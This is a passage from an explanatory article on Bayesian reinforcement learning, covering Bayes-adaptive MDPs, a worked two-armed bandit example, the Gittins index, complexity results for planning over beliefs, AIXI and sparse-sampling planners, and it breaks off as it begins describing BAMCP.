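# Amortised inference in Bayesian reinforcement learning: why agents approximate Bayes-optimal planning

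## Acting well in an unknown environment

Bayesian reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent should act when it does not know the rules of its environment. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a sequence of actions, collects rewards, and tries to make their total as large as possible. In the Bayesian version, the agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the environments it might be in, and updates it after each observation. Under these assumptions, there is an exact answer to how much reward the agent should give up now to learn something useful for later. This is called the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and it is otherwise often handled with rules of thumb. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, count a principled treatment of this trade-off among the main attractions of the Bayesian approach.

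The policy that is optimal given the agent's uncertainty almost always takes too much computation to find exactly, so much of the field consists of ways to approximate it. Tree search, meta-learning and in-context learning can all be used for this. Tree search plans at decision time by simulating possible futures and concentrating on the promising ones. In meta-learning, a designer trains one agent beforehand on many tasks from a distribution so that it adapts quickly to a new one. With in-context learning, an agent adapts to a new task using only its input history, while the network's weights stay fixed.

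### States, beliefs and Bayes' rule

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects by following it, either up to some final step (the horizon) or with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards more.

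Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

A state's optimal value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average optimal value of the next state, for the action that makes this total largest. An agent that knows the reward function $R$ and the transition function $T$ could in theory compute these values before its first move, and would have nothing left to learn.

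In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state in full. It receives an observation $o$ instead, with a probability $\Omega(o \mid s',a)$ that depends on the state it has reached. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use the example of an online shop that suggests products to a customer: the shop sees the contents of the basket but perhaps not the customer's age. The agent has to infer what it cannot see from the whole run of actions and observations so far, and the result of that inference is its *belief state*, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. After an action and an observation, the belief $b$ becomes

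$$b'(s') = \frac{\Omega(o \mid s',a)\, \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts the current state from the old belief and the transition probabilities. The factor $\Omega$ then gives more weight to the states that made the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the hidden state never changes, the sum equals the old belief and the update reduces to the familiar form of Bayes' rule, in which the new belief is proportional to the old belief times the likelihood of the observation.

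The agent cannot see the state, but it always knows its own belief because it computes it. So one can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observable MDP. This is conceptually useful because results and methods for MDPs then apply to beliefs as well, though Ghavamzadeh and colleagues remark that it brings no computational advantage.

### From an unknown environment to a Bayes-adaptive MDP

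Suppose an agent fully observes its physical state $s$ but does not know the transition probabilities. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever is unknown about them. The problem is then a POMDP whose full state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, of which the agent sees only $s$. In a general POMDP, the hidden part of the state can change while the agent is still inferring it, but here $\theta$ is fixed. As Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) point out in *VariBAD*, the belief concerns transition and reward functions that stay constant for the whole task. Old evidence about them therefore remains valid.

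If the environment is fixed, the agent's belief depends on how often it observed each transition, not on the order in which it observed them. The transition counts are therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the history that determines the belief. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) define their problem over complete histories, then note that unordered transition counts can replace them.

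The simplest case is an event with an unknown probability $p$ of success. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to represent beliefs about $p$. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The update adds one to $\alpha$ after a success or one to $\beta$ after a failure. The uniform prior, under which every value of $p$ is equally likely, is Beta(1,1) with mean 1/2. After one success the belief is Beta(2,1) with mean 2/3, and after one failure it is Beta(1,2) with mean 1/3. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to transitions among more than two states, with one count per possible next state. The predicted probability of each next state is its count divided by the total.

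The belief changes by a known rule, so it can join the physical state as part of the agent's situation. The pair $(s,b)$ goes by the name of *hyperstate*, and the MDP over hyperstates is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. Its Bellman equation, in the notation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is

$$V^*(s,b) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, V^*\big(s', BU(s,b,a,s')\big) \Big]$$

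$$\text{where}\quad P(s' \mid s,b,a) = \int b(\theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a;\theta)\, d\theta$$

This has the shape of the ordinary equation, with changes that are worth taking one at a time.

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which is known in this version. If the rewards are uncertain too, the agent uses their expected value under its belief and treats each reward it receives as further evidence.

$P(s' \mid s,b,a)$ is the *posterior predictive* probability of the next state. It averages the next-state probabilities under all the candidate environments, weighted by the agent's current confidence in each environment. Because the true $\theta$ does not appear in the equation, an agent that does not know $\theta$ can still write the equation down and, in principle, solve it.

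$BU$ stands for the Bayes update, which is deterministic. What happens after the agent acts is random, but the action and its outcome together determine the new belief.

The last term, $V^*(s', BU(\ldots))$, accounts for the value of learning, and the equation has no separate bonus for curiosity. An informative action leads to beliefs under which the agent can choose better. These beliefs have higher values, which raise the value of the action. Information that would change no later choice adds nothing. In this setting, information also cannot hurt on average. The expected return of any fixed plan is an average over environments weighted by the belief, so it is linear in the belief. $V^*$ is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex, so its average over the beliefs the agent might come to hold is at least its value at the agent's current belief.

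A policy that attains $V^*(s,b)$ is *Bayes-optimal*. It has the highest expected return under the agent's prior, including the later reward that comes from what the agent learns by acting.

The idea is older than its current name. In 1956, Richard Bellman wrote about a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines of unknown quality. He and Robert Kalaba then took up the general case in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, revised in February 1959. They considered a decision-making device that works under anything from complete knowledge to total ignorance of the underlying process, and that may gain information as the process unfolds. Their algorithm began by treating the state as an ordered pair of the physical state and an "information pattern" that summarises the history, according to Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*. *Planning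 to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) credits Bellman and Kalaba with the earliest formulation of Bayesian reinforcement learning.

Several doctoral theses carried the idea further. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (Silver, 1963) dropped the usual assumption that the decision maker knows the transition probabilities and rewards exactly. *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (Martin, 1967) began as a 1965 thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kurano (1972), in *Discrete-Time Markovian Decision Processes with an Unknown Parameter*, named Martin first among those who had studied the Bayesian version. Papers that use the term Bayes-adaptive MDP usually cite *Optimal learning* (Duff, 2002), a thesis in which Duff kept the full Bayesian model and looked for approximations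 through simulation and function approximators.

### Two pulls of a two-armed bandit

A bandit has only one physical state, so the hyperstate is just the belief, and a small case can be worked out by hand. An agent has two pulls and can choose either of two arms each time. It knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the agent's prior over $p$ is uniform. There is no discounting. Which arm should the agent pull first?

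A has the higher expected immediate reward, 0.55 against 0.5. To check whether A is also the better first choice over both pulls, we can draw the *belief tree*, which contains all action and observation sequences from the present belief, with the updated belief at each node. *Backward induction* then computes values at the leaves and works back to the root. No reward remains after the second pull, so the value there is zero. The value just before the second pull is the larger of the two expected rewards.

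If the agent pulls A first, it learns nothing about B. Its belief about B still has mean 0.5, so A is the better second pull, and the total is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10.

If it started with B and won, which it expects with probability one half, its belief about B is Beta(2,1). The mean is 2/3, more than 0.55, and so it should stay with B. If it lost, the belief is Beta(1,2) with mean 1/3, and it should move to A. Working back to the root gives

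$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.55 \approx 1.108$$

So the agent should pull B first, although B's first pull is worth less than A's. The other plans do worse:

| First pull | Second pull | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| B | B after a win, A after a loss | 1.108 |
| A | A | 1.10 |
| A | B | 1.05 |
| B | A, whatever happened | 1.05 |
| B | B, whatever happened | 1.00 |
| B | A after a win, B after a loss | 0.942 |

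Trying B lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.05 but raises that of the second from 0.55 to about 0.608, because the agent can respond to what it saw. The gain of 0.058 is only slightly larger than the loss, so small changes can make A the better choice. If A gave a reward with probability 0.56 instead, two pulls of A would have an expected total of 1.12, against 1.113 for trying B. A discount factor below 6/7 on the second pull would also make A the right choice. Additional pulls favour trying B. With three pulls, backward induction over the larger tree gives 1.725 for starting with B and 1.65 for pulling A throughout, so B's advantage grows from 0.008 to 0.075.

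Suppose an agent treats the mean of its current belief as the truth. If the mean is 0.55 for A and 0.5 for B, it pulls A. This teaches it nothing about B, so it faces the same comparison next time and would still be pulling A after a thousand pulls. Control theorists call this rule certainty equivalence. Duff and Barto discuss it and quote a 1965 warning that it may never supply the information needed to recognise a good option that looked bad at first.

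Keeping B after a win is an instance of the "stay-on-a-winner" rule, which Berry proved for two unknown arms with independent priors in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit*. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* shows that the rule also holds for one known and one unknown arm when there is a charge for switching arms.

How good is 1.108? Suppose someone tells the agent the true value of $p$ before it starts. It then pulls B twice if $p$ exceeds 0.55 and A twice otherwise. Each pull earns the larger of $p$ and 0.55, and the average of that over the uniform prior is

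$$0.55 \times 0.55 + \int_{0.55}^{1} p\, dp = 0.3025 + 0.34875 = 0.65125$$

or 1.3025 for two pulls. No uninformed agent can reach this. The informed agent picks the best plan separately for every value of $p$, while the uninformed one has to commit to a single plan for all of them and can adjust it only in response to wins and losses. Guez and colleagues state the general bound: a Bayes-optimal policy never expects more than the optimal policy of an agent that knows the model, and the two are equal if, for example, the prior puts all its weight on the true model. A shortfall against the informed agent is therefore no sign of bad planning. In this example about 0.194 of expected reward is simply out of reach.

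With more than one physical state, the same calculation can produce behaviour that looks like a methodical search. Zintgraf and colleagues place an agent in a grid where the goal lies in an unknown cell of a marked region. The agent's belief starts uniform over those cells. When it finds a cell empty, that cell's probability drops to zero and the probabilities of the rest rise. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells without wasting steps on those it has ruled out. The test runs for six episodes of 15 steps, and the agent begins each episode at the same starting position. From the second episode onwards, the Bayes-optimal agent does as well as one that knew the goal all along.

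That result depends on how many episodes the agent plans over. The agent keeps its belief when its position resets between episodes, and the designer can set the planning horizon to span several of them. The agent then plans with the knowledge that what it learns in the first episode will be useful in all the later ones. An agent that planned for one episode at a time would have less reason to explore, just as the bandit agent with only one pull left should take A.

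### Optimality relative to the prior

The word "optimal" in all this refers to an average. Duff defines it with respect to a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to encounter, and in any particular environment a Bayes-optimal policy can lose to a cruder one. The bandit shows how often. For a given true value of $p$, the policy that tries B first earns

$$p + p^2 + (1-p) \times 0.55 = 0.55 + 0.45p + p^2$$

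in expectation, against 1.10 for pulling A twice. If $p$ is 0.9 it earns 1.765. At 0.2 it earns only 0.68. The two policies break even exactly at $p = 0.55$, so under the uniform prior there is a 55 per cent chance that the agent is in a world where it would have done better never to touch B. Trying B is still right, because the gains in the other 45 per cent are larger than the losses.

The choice also depends on the shape of the prior, not just its mean. Suppose the agent still expects B to pay half the time but holds a Beta(2,2) prior, which favours values of $p$ near 0.5. A win then raises the mean only to 0.6, trying B first is worth 1.075, and the optimal policy is to pull A twice. If the agent instead thinks that B either always pays or never does, with equal probability, a single pull reveals which, and trying B first is worth 1.275. B's first pull has the same expected payment under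 each prior, but the amount the agent can expect to learn from it differs.

A policy is Bayes-optimal only relative to a prior, and solving the Bellman equation does not test whether that prior is sensible. An agent with a bad prior can plan perfectly and still do badly. In the classical setting, a designer writes the prior down, for instance as starting counts for a Dirichlet distribution. In meta-learning, the prior may instead be implicit in the training environments. *VariBASed* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) requires only a generator of training environments to sample from, and training aims at the policy that is Bayes-optimal for a prior that reflects the environments the generator produces.

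## Why the exact solution cannot be computed

The two-pull bandit took a few lines of arithmetic, and backward induction works the same way for twenty pulls or for an MDP with many states. In principle, an agent could solve any finite problem by building a larger tree, but this requires two computations, either of which can be hard even when the other is easy. The agent has to work out what it would believe after each possible history, and it has to find the best action at each point while allowing for everything it might believe later.

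### Computing the belief and planning over it

Take an agent with a prior $b_0(\theta)$ over environments. It has taken actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ and passed through states $s_0,\dots,s_t$. Its belief is now

$$b_t(\theta) = \frac{b_0(\theta)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i;\theta)}{\int b_0(\theta')\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} T(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i;\theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The numerator covers a single environment and takes about $t$ multiplications. The denominator sums or integrates the same product over every environment the prior allows. The sum is short if there are only a few candidate environments. For a Dirichlet prior, the integral has a closed form, so the agent only has to add one to a count. Most other priors have no such shortcut. An MDP with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 transition distributions, each with nine free probabilities, so the integral can run over 360 dimensions.

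Updating a belief can be hard even for an agent that does not plan ahead. Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard*, studied a network of agents who each receive a private signal about whether a claim is true, then repeatedly announce which answer they think is more likely. Each agent sees its neighbours' announcements and updates by Bayes' rule. It cares only about the current round, so it has no need to plan. But to interpret an announcement, it has to consider what the neighbour may have seen and what the neighbour's own neighbours may have announced.

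By the third round, working out the right announcement is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size). Approximation does not help, because in the networks that Hazła and colleagues construct, it is NP-hard even to tell a belief that puts nearly all its weight on "true" from one that puts nearly all of it on "false".

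Now suppose the agent gets its beliefs for free. Over $H$ steps with observations $o_1,\dots,o_H$ and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_H$, it still has to compute

$$\max_{a_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_1}\,\max_{a_2}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_2}\cdots\max_{a_H}\,\mathbb{E}_{o_H}\big[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H\,\big]$$

The maxima and expectations alternate because the agent can respond to what it observes between actions. If all the maxima came first, the agent would commit to a fixed list of actions, which in the two-pull bandit gives 1.10, the value of pulling A twice. If the expectation over environments came first, the agent would choose with full knowledge of the environment, which gives 1.3025. Computing the correct value, 1.108, requires keeping the alternating order and therefore finding a best action separately for every history the agent might have seen.

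### Counting histories and beliefs

With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations after each, a tree of depth $H$ has $(|A||O|)^H$ paths. A two-armed bandit where each pull either wins or loses has four branches per pull, so 20 pulls give $4^{20}$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, histories.

Most of these histories lead to the same beliefs, though, because a belief depends only on four counts, the wins and losses on each arm. There are only 10,626 combinations of counts with a total of at most 20, so an ordinary computer can find the exact solution to this bandit by backward induction almost instantly.

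The saving shrinks as the problem grows. Ten arms need 20 counts, which can take about $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ different combinations of values after exactly 20 pulls. Storing one eight-byte number for each combination would take over half a terabyte. The number of possible beliefs for $K$ arms after $n$ pulls is $\binom{n+2K-1}{2K-1}$. This is polynomial in $n$ for fixed $K$, but grows much faster if $K$ increases too.

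| Problem | Histories of 20 steps | Distinct counts after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 2 arms | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 1,771 |
| Bandit with 10 arms | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ |
| MDP with 10 states and 4 actions | up to $1.1 \times 10^{32}$ | up to more than $10^{24}$ |

The last row is a small MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and unknown transitions. The agent has to track $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ counts, one for each combination of state, action and next state. If every transition is possible, there are $40^{20}$ 20-step histories from a given starting state. Merging them by their counts helps much less than in a bandit, because each transition has to begin where the last one ended. About $2.6 \times 10^{27}$ of these histories leave each state exactly twice. The counts and the starting state fix everything about such a history except the order in which the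 agent used the two exits from each state, so at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ histories can share one set of counts. The agent can therefore reach more than $10^{24}$ different beliefs after 20 steps.

Ten states is also very few. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Six features, such as where the robot is and whether there is mail, describe its situation and already make 400 states. With the example's seven actions, a robot that knew nothing about the transitions would have to track over a million counts.

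### The Gittins index

For bandits there is a way round the joint count. In 1979 John Gittins published a solution for an agent that plays for ever, discounts future rewards by a constant factor $\gamma$, and has independent arms. Such an agent never has to consider its arms jointly. It can compute one number for each arm from that arm's own record and then pull the arm with the highest number. For an arm with belief $b$, this number, the Gittins index, is

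$$G(b) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t \mid b\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t \mid b\big]}$$

Here $\tau$ is the time when the agent stops pulling the arm, and it can depend on the wins and losses so far. The index is the highest ratio of discounted reward to discounted number of pulls that any stopping rule can achieve.

If the arm's success probability is known, the index is that probability. For arm B from the earlier example, with its uniform prior, take $\gamma = 0.9$ and the rule "pull until the first loss". The chance that the arm starts with $n$ wins in a row is $1/(n+1)$. Summing over $n$ gives an expected discounted reward of about 1.73 over about 2.56 discounted pulls, a ratio of 0.677. The best rule gives about 0.70, which is B's index. The agent should prefer B, which it expects to succeed half the time, to any known arm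 that succeeds less than about 70 per cent of the time. The difference between 50 and 70 per cent reflects the value of learning about B and being free to leave it.

The computation is small because it handles one arm at a time. With up to 200 pulls, an arm has 20,301 possible pairs of win and loss counts, and if all the arms have the same prior, one table of indices works for any number of them. Arumugam and Singh credit Duff and Barto with recognising that this makes the Bayes-optimal solution tractable for bandits.

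The theorem requires each arm to stay unchanged while the agent pulls others. It does not apply if one arm's result also changes the agent's belief about another, or if the number of pulls is fixed, since each pull of one arm then leaves less time for the others. In a general MDP, the condition fails in a more basic way because actions move the agent. Suppose arm B is ten steps from arm A. B's index is calculated as if the agent could leave B at any time and return to A immediately, but the agent would have to walk back. The agent can also learn about a distant state only by travelling through others, so the value of going there depends on its beliefs about the whole route, and no action can be scored from its own record alone.

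### What the complexity results prove

An algorithm that searches the whole tree is slow because the tree is so large, but a better algorithm might avoid the tree altogether, as Gittins's does for bandits. Complexity theorists address this question by studying how much time or memory the best possible algorithm needs as the problem grows.

The standard result is the proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, that planning in a finite POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. The problem is to decide, given tables of the POMDP's probabilities and rewards, whether some policy has an expected total reward of at least $B$ over a horizon $H$. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. NP lies inside PSPACE,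 so a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would give one for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist, though nobody has proved that it cannot.

Computing time is a tighter constraint than memory. An agent can search the tree depth-first, storing only the current path and the best value so far at each level. This takes little memory, but the agent must still visit exponentially many leaves.

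The result assumes that the input encodes the horizon in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 counts as 1,000 symbols instead of four digits (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026, *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*). A bound that is polynomial in the input size can therefore also grow polynomially with $H$. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) instead restricts the horizon relative to the number of states, because the upper bounds need not hold without a restriction. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, know of no result for horizons written in binary.

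For a fully observable MDP, an algorithm can answer the same question in time polynomial in the number of states. But the MDP over beliefs can have exponentially many states, so the same algorithm can take exponential time to solve it.

Infinite-horizon problems are harder still. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold. Brice and colleagues note that this holds with and without discounting. Discounting does let an agent approximate the optimal value by solving a finite problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95, the discounted rewards after the first 149 steps add up to less than 0.01, so planning for those steps is enough to get within 0.01 of the optimal value. But no algorithm can always settle the exact comparison. If the optimal value equals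 the threshold, solving longer finite problems gives closer approximations but never shows whether the optimal value exceeds the threshold.

### When the hidden environment never changes

A Bayes-adaptive agent's hidden environment is fixed, so the agent faces only a special case of the POMDP problem, which could be easier than the general one. Bovy and colleagues list two special cases in which the finite-horizon problem is NP-complete rather than PSPACE-complete: POMDPs where the agent observes nothing, and POMDPs where transitions and observations are deterministic.

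Keeping the environment fixed does not by itself make an optimal policy easy to compute. Researchers have studied this problem under many names, including hidden-model, multi-model, contextual and latent MDPs. In *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) study the version in which the MDP is drawn at random from a distribution at the start. They credit earlier work by Steimle and colleagues and by Chadès and colleagues with showing that computing an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even when the agent knows the distribution and every MDP in it.

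The original 1987 proof shows why. As Bovy and colleagues describe it, the first step selects one clause of a logical formula at random, without revealing to the agent which one. In a small variation, the choice of clause is the only thing hidden from the agent. Suppose the formula is "($x$ or $y$) and (not $x$ or not $y$)". The agent sets $x$, and a fair coin sets $y$. Each of the two clauses has its own environment, with equal prior probability. In each environment, the run ends with a reward of 1 as soon as that environment's clause comes true, and with 0 if it never does. The agent sees the coin and its own choices, so it fully observes its physical state.

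If the coin falls first, the agent can set $x$ to the opposite of $y$, which makes both clauses true and gives a reward of 1. If the agent has to move first, its choice makes one clause true and leaves the other with an even chance, so its expected reward is 3/4.

The same construction works for a formula with any number of clauses and variables. The agent can expect a reward of exactly 1 only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall. The agent learns nothing useful from seeing that the run has not ended, because this only rules out clauses it already knows to be true. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the standard PSPACE-complete problem, so planning is PSPACE-hard even when the environment is static, the prior is known and the physical state is visible. The undecidability result concerns POMDPs in general and does not by itself show that planning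 is undecidable in environments that never change.

There is a related literature on agents that have no prior and want to do well in the worst of $n$ candidate environments. Bovy and colleagues cite proofs that this is PSPACE-complete for finite horizons too. The two problems are closely connected. If $V_i^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$, and policies can randomise, then

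$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i^\pi = \min_p \max_\pi \sum_i p_i V_i^\pi$$

The right-hand side is the Bayes-optimal value under the least favourable prior $p$. A worst-case planner therefore has to solve a Bayesian planning problem and also find the prior.

Planning is easier if every candidate environment is deterministic. Each observation then either fits all the remaining candidates or rules some out, so $n$ candidates can produce at most $n$ different histories under a given deterministic plan. An agent can write down such a plan compactly, which puts the problem in NP. The grid search from the previous section is an example if the agent's moves always succeed. Its plan is a single route until it finds the goal.

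### Planning until the uncertainty is gone

An agent that has identified its environment can follow the optimal policy for that MDP. Arumugam and Singh use this to measure how hard a BAMDP is to solve. They assume a finite set $\Theta$ of candidate environments that includes the true one. The *information horizon* of a policy is the first step by which an agent following it is certain of its environment, whatever happens along the way. The BAMDP's information horizon $I$ is the largest of these values over all policies.

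Ordinary backward induction over a finite set $X$ of hyperstates takes time proportional to $|X||A||S||\Theta|H$. With the information horizon, the agent first solves each candidate MDP separately, then does backward induction over hyperstates only from step $I$ back to the start. The cost falls to

$$|\Theta||S||A|\,\big(\,|X|\,I + |S|\,(H-I)\,\big)$$

If the horizon is 1,000 steps and every policy identifies the environment within 10, the huge factor $|X|$ multiplies 10 instead of 1,000. This shortens the problem but does not reduce the number of beliefs.

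The definition is demanding because a single policy that never resolves the agent's uncertainty makes $I$ infinite. In the two-armed bandit, always pulling A is such a policy, since it teaches the agent nothing about B. Noise also makes $I$ infinite. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. Any run of results is possible with either coin, so the agent's belief approaches certainty but never reaches it. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that taking the largest value over all policies can be too strict, and suggest restricting the set of policies.

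They also propose rounding the beliefs. The agent replaces each belief with the nearest one from a finite set that covers all beliefs to within a distance $d$ and includes complete certainty of each environment. Nearly certain beliefs may then be rounded to certain ones, which can make the information horizon finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most $4d(H-h)(H-h+1)^2$ from step $h$ onwards. For the first of 20 steps, this is $30{,}400\,d$, so guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 20 requires a $d$ of about 0.00003. With two candidate environments, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, and about 15,000 points are enough. With ten, the number of points grows roughly as the ninth power of $1/d$, which makes the guarantee impractical. Coarser rounding may do much better in practice than this bound suggests.

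Chen and colleagues deal with noise by accepting a small chance of error. They assume that in every state and for every action, any two of the $L$ candidate MDPs give next-state distributions that differ by at least $\delta$ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). After about $2\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\delta^2$ steps, the agent can identify its environment with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. Their algorithm plans over all histories up to that step, then follows the optimal policy for the most likely MDP. The bound on its running time is exponential in the length of this initial window rather than the full horizon. However, for ten MDPs with 10 states and 4 actions, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the window is about 55 steps and the bound is around $10^{88}$ operations. Chen and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better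 in general if, as is widely assumed, certain logic problems take exponential time.

### AIXI and the prior over all computable environments

So far the agent has had a prior that someone could write down and update. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described an agent, AIXI, whose prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each additional bit halves it. With $e_i$ for the observation and reward at step $i$, $U$ for a universal computer and $m$ for the last step, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

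$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big[r_t+\dots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the planning problem described earlier. The last sum serves as the belief by adding up the weights of all programs that would produce the given observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. To find these programs, the agent would have to run every possible program. Some run forever without producing the next output, and no general procedure can identify them all. This is the halting problem, and it makes AIXI incomputable even with a horizon of a single step.

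Hutter also defined a bounded version that considers only programs up to a given length $l$ and a given running time per step. It is computable, but the computation it needs grows in proportion to $2^l$, which is already about $10^{30}$ when $l$ is 100 bits.

### Typical problems and approximate answers

A hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm handles every case, unless a widely held conjecture is false, but the hard cases it uses may never arise in practice. Hazła and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their intractable networks are common. Problems that people care about also tend to have structure, and Boutilier and colleagues survey ways of exploiting it. In their office example, whether the robot tidies the laboratory does not affect whether mail arrives, and an agent that knows this has far fewer than a million things to learn.

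The proofs also require more accuracy than an agent usually needs. In the construction with clauses and coins, suppose the agent's best strategy fails for only one of 10 clauses and only one of the $2^{20}$ ways that 20 coins can fall. Its expected reward is then about 0.9999999. An exact algorithm has to detect that the formula is unsatisfied, but no agent would notice the loss. Bovy and colleagues also prove that a POMDP remains PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half the time. This proof similarly depends on runs in which the agent never sees the true state, which have a probability of about one in a million over 20 steps.

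Hazła and colleagues remark that the 1987 theorem does not extend to approximation. Later results partly fill this gap. Brice and colleagues find that the finite-horizon problem stays PSPACE-complete even when an approximate answer is enough, but in their version the tolerance is part of the input and can be extremely small. The result of Chen and colleagues is more troubling for a Bayesian agent. Even if the candidate MDPs are well separated, it is NP-hard to approximate the optimal value to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and $1/\varepsilon$.

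An agent that is about to act only needs a good next action, though, not the optimal value. In the two-pull bandit, it will pick the right arm if its estimate of each first move's value is within 0.004 of the truth. With worse estimates it might pick A, and if it plays correctly from then on, it loses 0.008 out of 1.108, less than one per cent.

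## Approximating the plan by sampling at decision time

An agent that only needs its next action can leave most of the belief tree unexplored. It can sample a few of the observations that might follow an action from its model and average over them, instead of listing them all. It repeats this at each decision, using its current belief.

### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, worked out what such sampling can guarantee. Their agent has a *generative model*, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns the reward and a randomly drawn next state. From the current state, the algorithm tries each of the $k$ actions $C$ times. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth $H$, then sets the values at the bottom to zero and works back up:

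$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \hat V_{h-1}(s'_i) \Big]$$

This is backward induction with a sample average in place of the exact expectation. The tree has $(kC)^H$ leaves regardless of how many states the environment has, even if there are infinitely many. A few samples give a poor estimate of the distribution over next states, but the agent only needs the average value of those states, which is much easier to estimate. If sampling adds an error of at most $\lambda$ at each level of the tree, the total sampling error is at most $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$, because discounting multiplies the error from the level below by $\gamma$.

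The tree still grows exponentially with depth, and the guarantee requires a deep tree. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can earn more than 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues require a depth $H$ of 79 and a sample count $C$ of about 55 billion per action, which gives over $10^{870}$ leaves. Sampling less at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less, reduces the running time to about its square root. In practice, designers choose a small $C$ and $H$ and give up the guarantee.

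No planner that relies on a simulator alone can avoid the exponent in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a binary tree of depth $H$ in which a single random leaf holds a reward. The states above the leaves give no information about which leaf it is, so a planner needs on the order of $2^H$ calls to find it. Planners can do better in environments with more structure. For continuous MDPs, for instance, *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) proposes a planner whose branches share layers of sampled states instead of each growing a separate subtree.

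The same algorithm can plan over beliefs if it simulates the Bayes-adaptive MDP. At each node, the agent draws an environment from that node's belief, draws the next state from that environment, and updates the belief for the node below. Unless the prior is as convenient as a Dirichlet, each update may itself need a slow approximation, which the agent has to run at every node in the tree.

### Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning

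In 2012 Guez and colleagues removed this cost with an algorithm they named Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP. It is a form of Monte-Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one simulated run at a time. Each simulation goes as follows:

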